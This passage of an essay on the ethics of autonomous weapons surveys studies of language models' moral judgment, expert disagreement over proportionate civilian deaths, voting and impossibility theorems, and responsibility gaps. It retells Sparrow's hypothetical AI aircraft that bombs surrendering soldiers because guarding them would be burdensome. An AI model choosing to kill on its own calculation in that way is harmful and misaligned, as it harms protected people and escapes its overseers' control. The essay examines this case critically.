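Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional passages before unrelated moral scenarios, describing things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In difficult dilemmas, the passages shifted the four models' probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points. In some scenarios with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made one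 small model about 30 points less likely to choose that answer. Three of the models were small and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so the best current models may be less easily swayed. People may have the same weakness, since some experiments have found that they are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

A good judge should respond to relevant changes, as particularists would insist. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes known to affect people's judgements, such as replacing a stranger with a relative or describing a victim's screams. Most of the changes made the 22 models 5 to 15 points more likely to break a moral rule such as "do not kill". A survey of 132 people found shifts of a similar size, but people responded most when the victim was someone close to them, whereas most models responded most when the scenario spelled out the benefits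 of breaking the rule.

Models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers as people did when the details changed. An army that found a model's judgements matched its officers' on a hundred attacks therefore could not assume they would still match if the details were different. The effect of spelling out benefits is also worrying, because the consequences stayed the same. A commander might make a model more likely to approve an attack just by adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life".

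Together, these results undermine the claim that machines cannot get far in moral reasoning without a written code, but they do not show that language models' judgement is dependable. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that its researcher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* in 2026. They argue that current tests do not prove moral competence, and that such proof would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

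### Would better judgement restore the guarantee?

Even if a future model judged proportionality better than any general, engineers could not prove that it always judged correctly. A proof requires a specification of correct judgement, and nobody can write one if moral judgement is uncodifiable. Engineers would have to rely on testing, which can show that errors are rare but not that there are none. Testers would also need to know which verdicts were right, and experts disagree about the hard cases.

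A weapon's makers therefore face a trade-off. They can verify that it follows written rules, but the rules will be wrong in some cases. Learned judgement may be right more often, but the makers can only estimate how often.

The makers can also combine the two by letting a learned model choose among the attacks that written prohibitions allow. If the prohibitions include the coordinates of every known hospital, the makers might prove that the drone never targets those locations. They would have no such proof that it judges the tank beside the flats correctly. Better learned judgement would make such decisions more reliable, which could save many lives, but the guarantee would cover only the written rules.

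### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a moral mistake. They think that someone who decides to kill should do so for the right reasons, and they connect this with just war theory's requirement that people fight with a right intention. In their view, a machine cannot act for reasons at all. Acting for a reason involves something like believing that a fact counts in favour of the action, and they deny that AI has such attitudes.

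To support this, Purves and his colleagues ask us to imagine a sociopathic soldier who does not see harm to other people as a reason against anything, but who obeys the laws of war and kills only the people a conscientious soldier would kill. Many of us would still be uneasy about sending him to war. They accept that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but they think deploying large numbers of them as a matter of policy would be much worse. They see the use of autonomous weapons as similar, since the machines would also kill without appreciating why killing is a serious matter.

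Part of this unease may come from doubt that the sociopath will keep to the rules when nobody is watching, even though the example stipulates that he will. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent's reasons affect the rightness of what he does. John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing even if he only wants a reward. If Mill is correct, a machine that killed only when killing was justified would satisfy a guarantee of right action, whatever it lacked internally. If right action requires right reasons, and machines can't have reasons, even a perfectly accurate machine could not satisfy that guarantee.

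Real soldiers often fall short of this standard too. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to deploy a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. MacIntosh describes a case that fits this argument, in which we want to arm one side in a civil war but fear that it will use our weapons to take revenge for past religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons that we had programmed ourselves might fight the war without taking revenge. The argument is strong if the alternative is a vengeful militia, but it does not show that the absence of good reasons is harmless, which the example of the sociopathic soldier is meant to call into question.

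Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, rejects the idea of a machine that makes its own decisions but is not a moral agent. The post draws on his longer article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). If the machine is a genuine agent, he argues, it can respond to moral reasons and we may owe it moral consideration. If it is not, the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it, and so do the reasons. He compares the software to an office building full of workers who follow the same procedures, and sees no moral difference between them. (He uses the same dilemma against the claim that nobody would be responsible for the machine's killings.)

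*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly treats these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. This account fits written rules better than learned judgement. If engineers program a drone not to attack hospitals because they care about the patients, their concern explains why the drone spares a particular hospital. When a trained network rates a tank as worth destroying despite the risk to the residents next door, its designers may have wanted it to protect civilians in general, but none of them weighed those residents' lives against that tank. Robillard could answer that a general who sets a policy doesn't weigh every life either, but the general usually has officers who do some of the weighing on the spot, and the autonomous weapon replaces them.

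MacIntosh would let a machine choose its own behaviour only if, in the situations it is likely to face, it could act rightly and for the right reasons. Unlike Purves and his colleagues, he thinks a machine could meet this condition. It would have to choose actions because they are arguably right, justify its choices, learn from its moral mistakes and have goals of its own. He suggests it might not need to feel compassion if it became less likely to pursue a goal the more that goal would obstruct other people's goals. But he also concludes that a full moral agent must care about things, so on his account an unfeeling weapon would probably not be one.

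Language models can already write justifications and respond to objections, which partly meets MacIntosh's conditions. But the justification a model gives may not be the real reason for its choice. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

Purves and his colleagues do not think that their objection justifies an absolute ban. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the problem with such a ban by comparing a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but selects a wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation. The machine cannot act for moral reasons but selects a wrong target only 5% of the time. Over a thousand decisions, the soldier would make 150 more wrong choices than the machine, and it would be hard to justify these to the victims' families by saying that he acted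 for the right reasons.

Purves and his colleagues accept that machines could do so much better than soldiers that it would be right to use them. It would still count against the machines that they do not act for the right reasons, but the lives saved could outweigh this. They apply the same reasoning to landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. They accept that it would still be better in one important respect, since an ordinary mine also kills any civilian who steps on it.

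## Whose values should the weapon follow when people disagree?

The makers of a drone that judges proportionality have to decide how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. Many thoughtful people will think any limit they choose is wrong. Experts on the law and ethics of war and military officers disagree widely about such limits. Voting does not reliably settle the matter, because majorities can contradict themselves. The makers could let the drone attack only when almost everyone would approve, but then people would sometimes die because it held fire.

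### Disagreement and value pluralism

People disagree about values, and values may also conflict with one another. These are separate claims, and either could be true without the other.

Suppose one officer thinks that destroying the tank beside the block of flats would justify five civilian deaths, and another thinks it would justify none. There may be a correct answer even though they disagree, in which case at least one of them is mistaken.

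Value pluralism holds that there are several basic values that can conflict and have no common measure. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, argued in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all worth having, but that we cannot have all of them in full and have no single scale for deciding how much of one to give up for another. An officer could face this problem even if she disagreed with nobody, because she may owe protection both to the residents of the flats and to her own soldiers, whom the tank is about to shell.

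The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for such cases in 1986. Suppose the officer thinks neither striking nor waiting is better than the other. If the two options were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better. Now suppose a different fuse would save a few of the residents' windows. Striking with that fuse is better than striking without it, but she may still not think it better than waiting. If she doesn't, the original options were not equal. Raz called such options incommensurable. Critics reply that one option is better and she just doesn't know which. Utilitarians think well-being provides the common measure that Berlin said was missing.

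Disagreement makes a guarantee difficult because each person *i* may have a different set, *Rᵢ*(*s*), of actions they consider morally acceptable in situation *s*. Engineers might prove that a drone always stays within one officer's set, but that would guarantee the drone's morality only to people who share her standard.

Pluralism would remain a difficulty even if everyone agreed, though its seriousness depends on the kind of conflict. If striking and waiting are incommensurable but both acceptable, the drone may do either. But some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have thought that in a tragic conflict a person may do wrong whatever she chooses. If every choice is wrong, neither a machine nor a person can guarantee a moral action.

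### How many civilian deaths would experts accept?

Three Israeli researchers and two colleagues measured how much experts disagree about proportionality. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports the results in Hebrew. The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

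Everyone read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions stated that no less harmful attack would achieve the same result. Participants could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, that it was permissible at almost any cost in civilian lives, or that it was permissible up to some number of deaths, which they had to name. These are the limits they named:

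| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

A quarter of these academics would therefore accept at most 50 deaths in destroying the headquarters, while another quarter would accept 500 or more. The researchers proposed a lenient test of agreement, which a group passes if the middle half of its answers spans a range no larger than the group's median. They divided the academics and the officers into Americans and others, and all four groups failed the test for both targets. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters. The American officers' range for the same target was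 5.43 times their median.

The experts did seem to understand the rule. On average, they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, and most of them avoided the two extreme answers, whereas the public divided fairly evenly among all three. But the experts' limits varied little with combat experience or academic field. The American experts, however, set higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the English journal article on the study, concludes that the rule may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to follow it.

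These figures come from fairly small groups, with only 66 academics and 99 officers naming a limit for the headquarters. The scenarios were also short, so participants may have disagreed partly because they imagined different wars. In Just Security, Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen raised this objection to a similar survey, pointing out that real commanders know how a target fits into the wider operation and how civilians move around it.

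Janina Dill, who designed that survey, argued in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that once commanders have taken all this into account, somebody must still weigh lives against military gain, and that this is not a technical military judgement. She is right that more information would not remove the moral question, but it might narrow the range of answers. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who commented on the report by Statman and colleagues, thinks the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions, and different estimates of what the attack would achieve. The study can't show how much each contributed.

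The makers of a drone would need to settle all three. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that they had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, but the experts couldn't. A programmer would have to put this coefficient, *k*, into the drone's formula. A philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, suggests thinking about the rule through virtue ethics instead. That may help train commanders, but it gives engineers nothing definite to program.

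### Asking the public

If experts can't agree, designers might look for values that most people share. The largest attempt to find such values, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), concerned self-driving cars. Visitors to a website saw a car with failed brakes and chose whom it should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of people on each side, their ages, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

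The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. Nearly half a million visitors gave personal details, and none of the characteristics studied, such as sex, income or religiosity, reversed any of the nine preferences.

The strength of the preferences varied between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America.

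It may also be wrong for a machine to follow a widely shared preference. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that cars must not choose between people by age, a rule that conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must side with the public. They also warn that their visitors, who chose to take part, may not represent their countries.

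*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem, collected on the same website. In each version, one person's death would save five workers. On average across countries, 81% of participants would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. When that worker's body is what stops the trolley, 72% would divert it, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge into its path. All 42 countries ranked the three sacrifices in this order, but they differed considerably in how many people accepted each one. The sample was again far from representative, and the researchers estimate that a third of participants were young, college-educated men.

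In the proportionality study, experts similarly agreed that a headquarters justifies more deaths than an air base but disagreed on how many. That ranking is not enough for a drone, which has to determine whether a particular attack, with its expected number of deaths, is acceptable. This depends on how many deaths the target justifies, which people disagree about.

Surveys about war also show that people care whose lives are at stake. *Not Just a War Theory* reports that most Americans would risk some American soldiers' lives to save a larger number of foreign civilians, but that their commitment to proportionality is heavily biased towards protecting the soldiers. In *Inconstant Care*, Valentino and two colleagues connect differences between the American, British and Israeli publics with nationalism and with views about whether soldiers have consented to risk their lives.

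Factual assumptions also affect people's judgments. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) found that people are more willing to accept the deaths of unidentified bystanders in a combat zone, partly because they tend to assume that the bystanders are enemies. More encouragingly, the Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a recent experiment in which Americans preferred strikes that would kill fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed.

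To correct for partiality, Kremnitzer suggests that a commander ask how many of her own country's civilians she would consider it acceptable for an enemy to kill for a similar military gain. This may well make her more careful, but two impartial commanders can still give different answers.

Designers could also use the average answer. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models and measured how far each one's weighting of the nine factors was from the human average. The distance shrank by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size.

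So a machine can learn to imitate average opinion quite well, but average opinion can be wrong. Moral Machine visitors, on average, preferred to spare the young, a preference the German commission rejected. An average may even be a standard that nobody holds. If half the public would allow no civilian deaths and the other half would allow 100, a drone that followed the average would allow 50.

### Voting on a strike

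Voting seems fairer than averaging, because the drone would at least follow a choice that most people prefer. But there may be no such choice. Suppose a commander, a mayor and a lawyer must decide what the drone should do about the tank beside the flats. It can strike now, wait for the tank to move, or abort the mission. Each of them ranks the options from best to worst:

- Commander: strike, wait, abort.
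- Mayor: wait, abort, strike.
- Lawyer: abort, strike, wait.

The commander mainly wants the tank destroyed. The mayor would like it gone too, but not while it is beside the flats. The lawyer opposes the attack, but thinks that if it must happen, it should happen now, before the residents come home from work.

The commander and the lawyer prefer striking to waiting. The commander and the mayor prefer waiting to aborting. The mayor and the lawyer prefer aborting to striking. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the drone does, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

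Holding the votes one after another produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If the group first chooses between striking and waiting, striking wins that vote but then loses to aborting. If it starts with waiting and aborting, striking wins overall. If it starts with aborting and striking, waiting wins overall. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide whether the drone attacks.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered every possible rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked whether any rule could meet these conditions:

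- It works for any rankings that people may have, and always produces a complete group ranking without circles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce circles like the one above. Another rule gives each option two points for every first place and one for every second, which ties strike, wait and abort at three points each. Suppose the lawyer then changes her mind only about striking and waiting, and ranks abort first, wait second and strike third. Waiting now beats aborting by four points to three, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two, so the points rule breaks the third condition.

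Despite Arrow's theorem, some collective choices are not arbitrary. Designers can escape the theorem by using more information than rankings, such as how strongly each person feels, but they then need a way to compare how strongly the mayor and the commander feel. Majority preferences also stop going in circles when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. A limit on civilian deaths may well work like this, since an officer whose ideal limit is 30 will probably prefer 50 to 200. Majority voting then selects the median favourite, which was 50 among the officers who named a limit for the headquarters.

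This gives the engineers a number, but many people who voted for a different limit will still think it is wrong. The result also depends on who votes, since the academics' median was 125. The residents of the flats have the most at stake, and an army fighting their country is unlikely to give them a vote.

### The case against a single objective

Eckersley (2019) suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on constraints they may be free of, such as the impossibility of comparing different people's preferences. But he argues that even one person's moral principles can contradict each other, so that no formula can satisfy them all. He concludes that machines that make decisions about human lives, such as autonomous weapons, should not have an objective function, a formula that ranks every possible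 outcome from best to worst.

His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems in this field. One of the simplest uses four principles, given here in plain terms. First, some population of equally and extremely happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Second, making existing people happier while adding others whose lives are worth living does not make things worse. Third, a population whose members are equally happy can be at least as good as a happier but unequal one of the same size, if enough people in the unequal one are badly off. Fourth, if two populations are the same size and happiness is equal within each, the happier one is better.

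All four sound reasonable, but they can't all be true. Suppose that 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 are a population of the kind the first principle describes, and that lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living:

1. Raise all 1,000 people to 101, and add a million people at 1. The existing people gain and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is no worse.
2. Replace this with an equal population of the same size in which everyone has 2. If a million is enough, this is at least as good.
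3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.

It follows that an outcome with about a million people at 3 is better than one with 1,000 people at 100. But the first principle implies that the outcome with 1,000 people is at least as good. (If a million is not enough for the second step, some larger number will be.) A formula that ranks every outcome must break at least one of the principles.

Eckersley argues that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid this problem. If people's answers put A above B, B above C, and C above A, a network that turns them into a single ranking must contradict some of the answers. He also considers an imaginary parliament in which different ethical theories vote. This would still require deciding how much weight each theory gets, and he thinks the theorems would still apply.

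The theorem matters less for a drone than for a government deciding how many people should live in the distant future, because its first step adds a million people and a drone doesn't choose how many people will be born. Eckersley conjectures that similar contradictions will arise between other goods, such as freedom and fairness, which mathematicians have studied less. He lists the trade-offs a weapon might face between friendly soldiers, enemy soldiers, civilians and prisoners, but he doesn't prove that our principles about these contradict each other. For weapons, his argument is a reason to be cautious about a single formula, but it doesn't prove that every such formula is wrong.

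### A weapon that is unsure

Eckersley proposes making machines uncertain about their objectives. One way is to allow gaps in a machine's ranking of outcomes, so that one outcome can be better than another, equal to it, or not comparable with it. He thinks this describes people who are torn between two goods, like the officer in Raz's test, better than calling them indifferent does.

Eckersley proves that when comparisons form a circle, a machine must leave at least two of them open. Take the circle in which striking beats waiting, waiting beats aborting, and aborting beats striking. A designer can't keep the first two comparisons and leave only the third open, because if striking is better than waiting and waiting is better than aborting, then striking is better than aborting, which settles the third.

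The other way is to use probabilities. The machine might assign a 70% chance that striking is better than waiting. Eckersley shows that in a circle of *n* comparisons, at least one must have a probability of *1/n* or more of being violated. This is because every consistent ranking violates at least one comparison in the circle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. The best the drone can do is give each of the three people's rankings a probability of one third, which leaves each majority preference with a one-in-three chance of being violated.

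The machine must still handle the disagreement somehow. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but he admits that none of these is ideal. They are particularly awkward for a weapon. Doing nothing means waiting or aborting, which are two of the disputed options. Choosing at random would leave the residents' lives to chance, though he argues that it would at least not favour the same values every time.

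Asking a person is more attractive. Eckersley describes a rule under which the machine takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. A drone might strike if the probability that striking is best is 95%, and refer the case to its operator if it is 60%. But a weapon that asks for permission is not acting autonomously in that attack, and it can't ask while the enemy is jamming its radio. Somebody also has to choose the margin. Raising it reduces disputed killings but increases missed attacks, so people will disagree about the margin for the same reasons they disagree about the attacks.

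### The law of war as a common standard

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers don't need to choose between moral theories, because states have already agreed on rules for war. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, including states with very different religions and political systems. A drone that followed the law would follow a standard that the enemy's government also accepts.

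This reply is strong for some rules. Hardly anyone defends shooting a soldier who has surrendered, so a drone that never did so would be following nearly everyone's values. The reply is weaker for proportionality, because states agree on the word "excessive" but not on how much civilian harm that means. The rule's scope is also uncertain, because it applies only to attacks, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* notes that there is no common understanding of "attack".

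The vagueness also favours the attacker, who is the first to judge whether an attack is proportionate under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (JURIST, 2025) argues that a military power can call its own attacks proportionate and use the authority of legal language to persuade its allies. A government that chose a very high limit for its drones could similarly say that the drones had been proved to comply with the law. The proof might be sound, but it would show only that they complied with the government's interpretation of the law.

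Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who commented on the report by Statman and colleagues, thinks it is a mistake to look for a number. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to take precautions before an attack and investigate afterwards. He says that international courts have never convicted anyone merely for causing too many civilian deaths, and that in the few relevant convictions the attackers had taken no precautions.

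Duties like these are easier to put into software than a moral exchange rate. Engineers might prove that a drone never attacks before it has searched the area and given a warning. But after taking every precaution, the drone may still find that the tank hasn't moved and 12 residents are at home. Following Cohen's duties would have given it better information, but it would still have to decide whether to attack.

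### Acting only where reasonable views agree

Designers could instead limit the weapon to acts that every reasonable moral view permits. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same political principles for their own reasons. In the guarantee's notation, the drone would choose only actions in every person's *Rᵢ*(*s*).

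Reasonable people seem to agree on the morality of some military tasks. Almost everyone would approve of a gun that saves a ship's crew by shooting down a missile over the open sea, because it kills nobody. Attacking a tank in an empty desert is more controversial, because pacifists object to killing the soldiers inside. The weapon's designers would have to explain why pacifism isn't a reasonable view, or accept that their consensus leaves out some reasonable people.

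Agreement falls quickly once civilians are present. If the limit for attacking the headquarters were 30 civilian deaths, about three quarters of the officers who named a number would accept the drone's attacks as proportionate. The limit would have to fall to 10 for about three quarters of the members of the public who named a number to accept them. A sizeable part of the public would accept no civilian deaths, so the limit would have to be zero to satisfy them too.

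A limit of zero satisfies everyone only if everyone finds holding fire acceptable. They may not if the tank beside the flats is shelling a school and the drone could stop it with a strike that would kill one passer-by. Some people think it would be wrong to kill him, while others think it would be wrong to let the pupils die. No option is acceptable to both groups, so the drone needs a default that one group rejects.

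Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, which supports holding fire as the default, though less strongly as the number of pupils grows. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman discuss the same difficulty and suggest that states should avoid attacks in doubtful cases when their survival is not at stake, but should act on their best judgement when it is. They recognise that holding fire can have morally bad consequences, such as leaving civilians exposed to enemy attacks. Their distinction is sensible for a government that applies it honestly, but a government that wanted fewer restrictions on its drones would have a reason to describe any war as a fight for survival.

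### Rules for moral uncertainty

Philosophers have also proposed rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. One rule is to act on the theory that seems most likely. Another, which William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended in some form, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A person estimates how good or bad each action would be according to each theory, multiplies each estimate by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results for each action.

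Suppose the drone's designers give a 60% probability to a theory that supports striking the tank to save the pupils, and 40% to a theory that forbids killing the passer-by. They estimate that, compared with holding fire, striking is 10 units better according to the first theory and 30 units worse according to the second:

- 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so the drone holds fire.

If they set the wrong of killing the passer-by at 10 units instead of 30, the result changes:

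- 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the drone strikes.

The rule therefore needs a common unit for comparing theories, and neither theory provides one. The exchange rate *k* raised the same problem, but the designers now have to compare whole theories as well as lives and military gains. Acting on the more likely theory avoids this comparison, but the drone would then strike in both cases, despite a 40% chance that the strike was forbidden.

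Such rules are still useful because they make designers write down what they are unsure about and can prevent a drone from taking a grave moral risk for a small gain. But they can't restore the guarantee, because an action can be the most sensible one given the designers' uncertainty and still be wrong, just as a doctor can prescribe the most promising drug and harm the patient. People who reject the designers' probabilities also have no reason to accept the result.

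### Human armies disagree too

Officers already order attacks without first agreeing on how much civilian harm is proportionate. If a civilian's protection depends on which officer is on duty, a drone with a fixed limit on that harm might be fairer. Its army could publish and debate the limit before the war, whereas an officer may not know her own limit until she has to decide.

This is a good reason not to reject autonomous weapons merely because people disagree. It does not show that anyone can guarantee the weapons will kill morally, since human armies can't guarantee that either. Software also changes the effect of a contested choice. If 1,000 officers each use their own judgement, some will be too permissive and others too cautious. But if 1,000 drones run the same program, they will all share its mistake. They will all be too permissive if its limit is too high, and will all fail to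 stop attacks they should have stopped if it is too low.

An army could vary the limit from drone to drone to imitate its officers, but it would be hard to explain to a family that their relatives died because the drone above them happened to have a higher limit. A single limit treats civilians more equally. It also means that whoever chooses between 30 and 50 decides every attack that falls in between, wherever it takes place.

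## Who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly?

The person who sets a drone's limit on civilian deaths affects every attack it makes, but she may be far away and know nothing about any of them. The engineers who trained the drone may know even less. If it kills someone wrongly, somebody is usually to blame for building it carelessly or sending it to the wrong place. Blame is harder to assign when everyone took proper care. Some philosophers think that nobody could fairly be blamed then, and that this makes autonomous weapons immoral. Their argument is strongest for machines that choose their own goals and much weaker for the weapons armies have now.

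### How learning machines create a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. The philosopher John Danaher called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023), but researchers now debate it widely.

Matthias begins with ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases responsibility depends on control. An instruction manual (an unwritten one, for candles) gives the user control by describing what the object will do. On Matthias's account, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do.

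Some losses are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician, and society would bear the cost.

Matthias fears that learning machines will make such cases common. The vehicle might steer itself and store pictures of the ground it has crossed, with a note of how difficult each stretch was. If it then falls into a hole, the technician has given no command, and the programmer can point out that the method was sound and that the vehicle learned the misleading lesson on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work, not defects. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

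One of his other examples is less convincing. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a small child. The manufacturer may not have predicted the galloping, but it could have limited the dog's speed. People can often prevent a kind of harm without predicting the behaviour that would cause it.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft acts on full information and for reasons, not because of a targeting error or a confused order. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemies. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes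 charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, we cannot justly hold its programmers responsible for those deaths.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible either.
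4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow thinks we owe it to our enemies to have someone take responsibility for each death, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute a war crime if there is nobody to charge, and armies that did not fear prosecution would fight more brutally. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, so he does not reject a weapon over a single death for which nobody is responsible. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

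Sparrow would blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

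Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But he argues that if a machine really chose its own targets, the commander's orders would influence its choice without determining it, so punishing her for a wrongful killing would mean punishing her for a decision she did not control.

Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be blamed either, because we can blame only something we can punish, and punish only something that can suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would hardly satisfy a grieving relative if the robot did not suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that moved us to pity, we would have to care about it as we care about soldiers, and there would be little point in sending it to war in their place.

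Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own choices, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. He expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. If an army blamed the commander anyway, it would be treating her unfairly, but blaming nobody would be unfair to the people killed.

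### Blame, explanation and the wish to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that discussions like Sparrow's concentrate on only one of several gaps. They distinguish four, which can be applied to weapons as follows:

- There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for a wrong. This is the gap that concerns Matthias and Sparrow.
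- There is a moral accountability gap if people cannot explain their own actions to others. A commander may be unable to tell a family why her drone attacked their car, because she doesn't understand the software.
- There is a public accountability gap if officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. A private company's engineers may have chosen the drone's settings, and parliament may have no way to question them.
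- There is an active responsibility gap if the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. An engineer may think only about the drone's range and accuracy.

These gaps can occur separately. A commander might admit that she used a drone recklessly but be unable to explain why it fired. Or investigators might use the drone's records to explain the attack completely without finding that anyone did wrong.

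Danaher describes another problem, the retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people want to punish someone, and a robot may leave them without a suitable target. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, uses this idea to explain why compensation is not enough. A government can pay a victim's family without satisfying their resentment. But a wish to punish is not evidence that anyone is guilty, and Danaher warns that it can lead people to find a scapegoat.

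A responsibility gap is also easy to confuse with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to divide the blame. Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved.

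Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think large organisations can also produce real culpability gaps, even without learning machines, because each person may have a legitimate excuse. Oimann replies that the group is still responsible in such cases. In the earlier example of the drone over a town, half of the people it flagged were civilians. Suppose the engineers knew how accurate its classifier was and an intelligence officer knew how few combatants the town held, but nobody combined the two facts. Each person would have some excuse, but the army wouldn't, because it could have assigned someone to combine them.

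### A weapon or a soldier?

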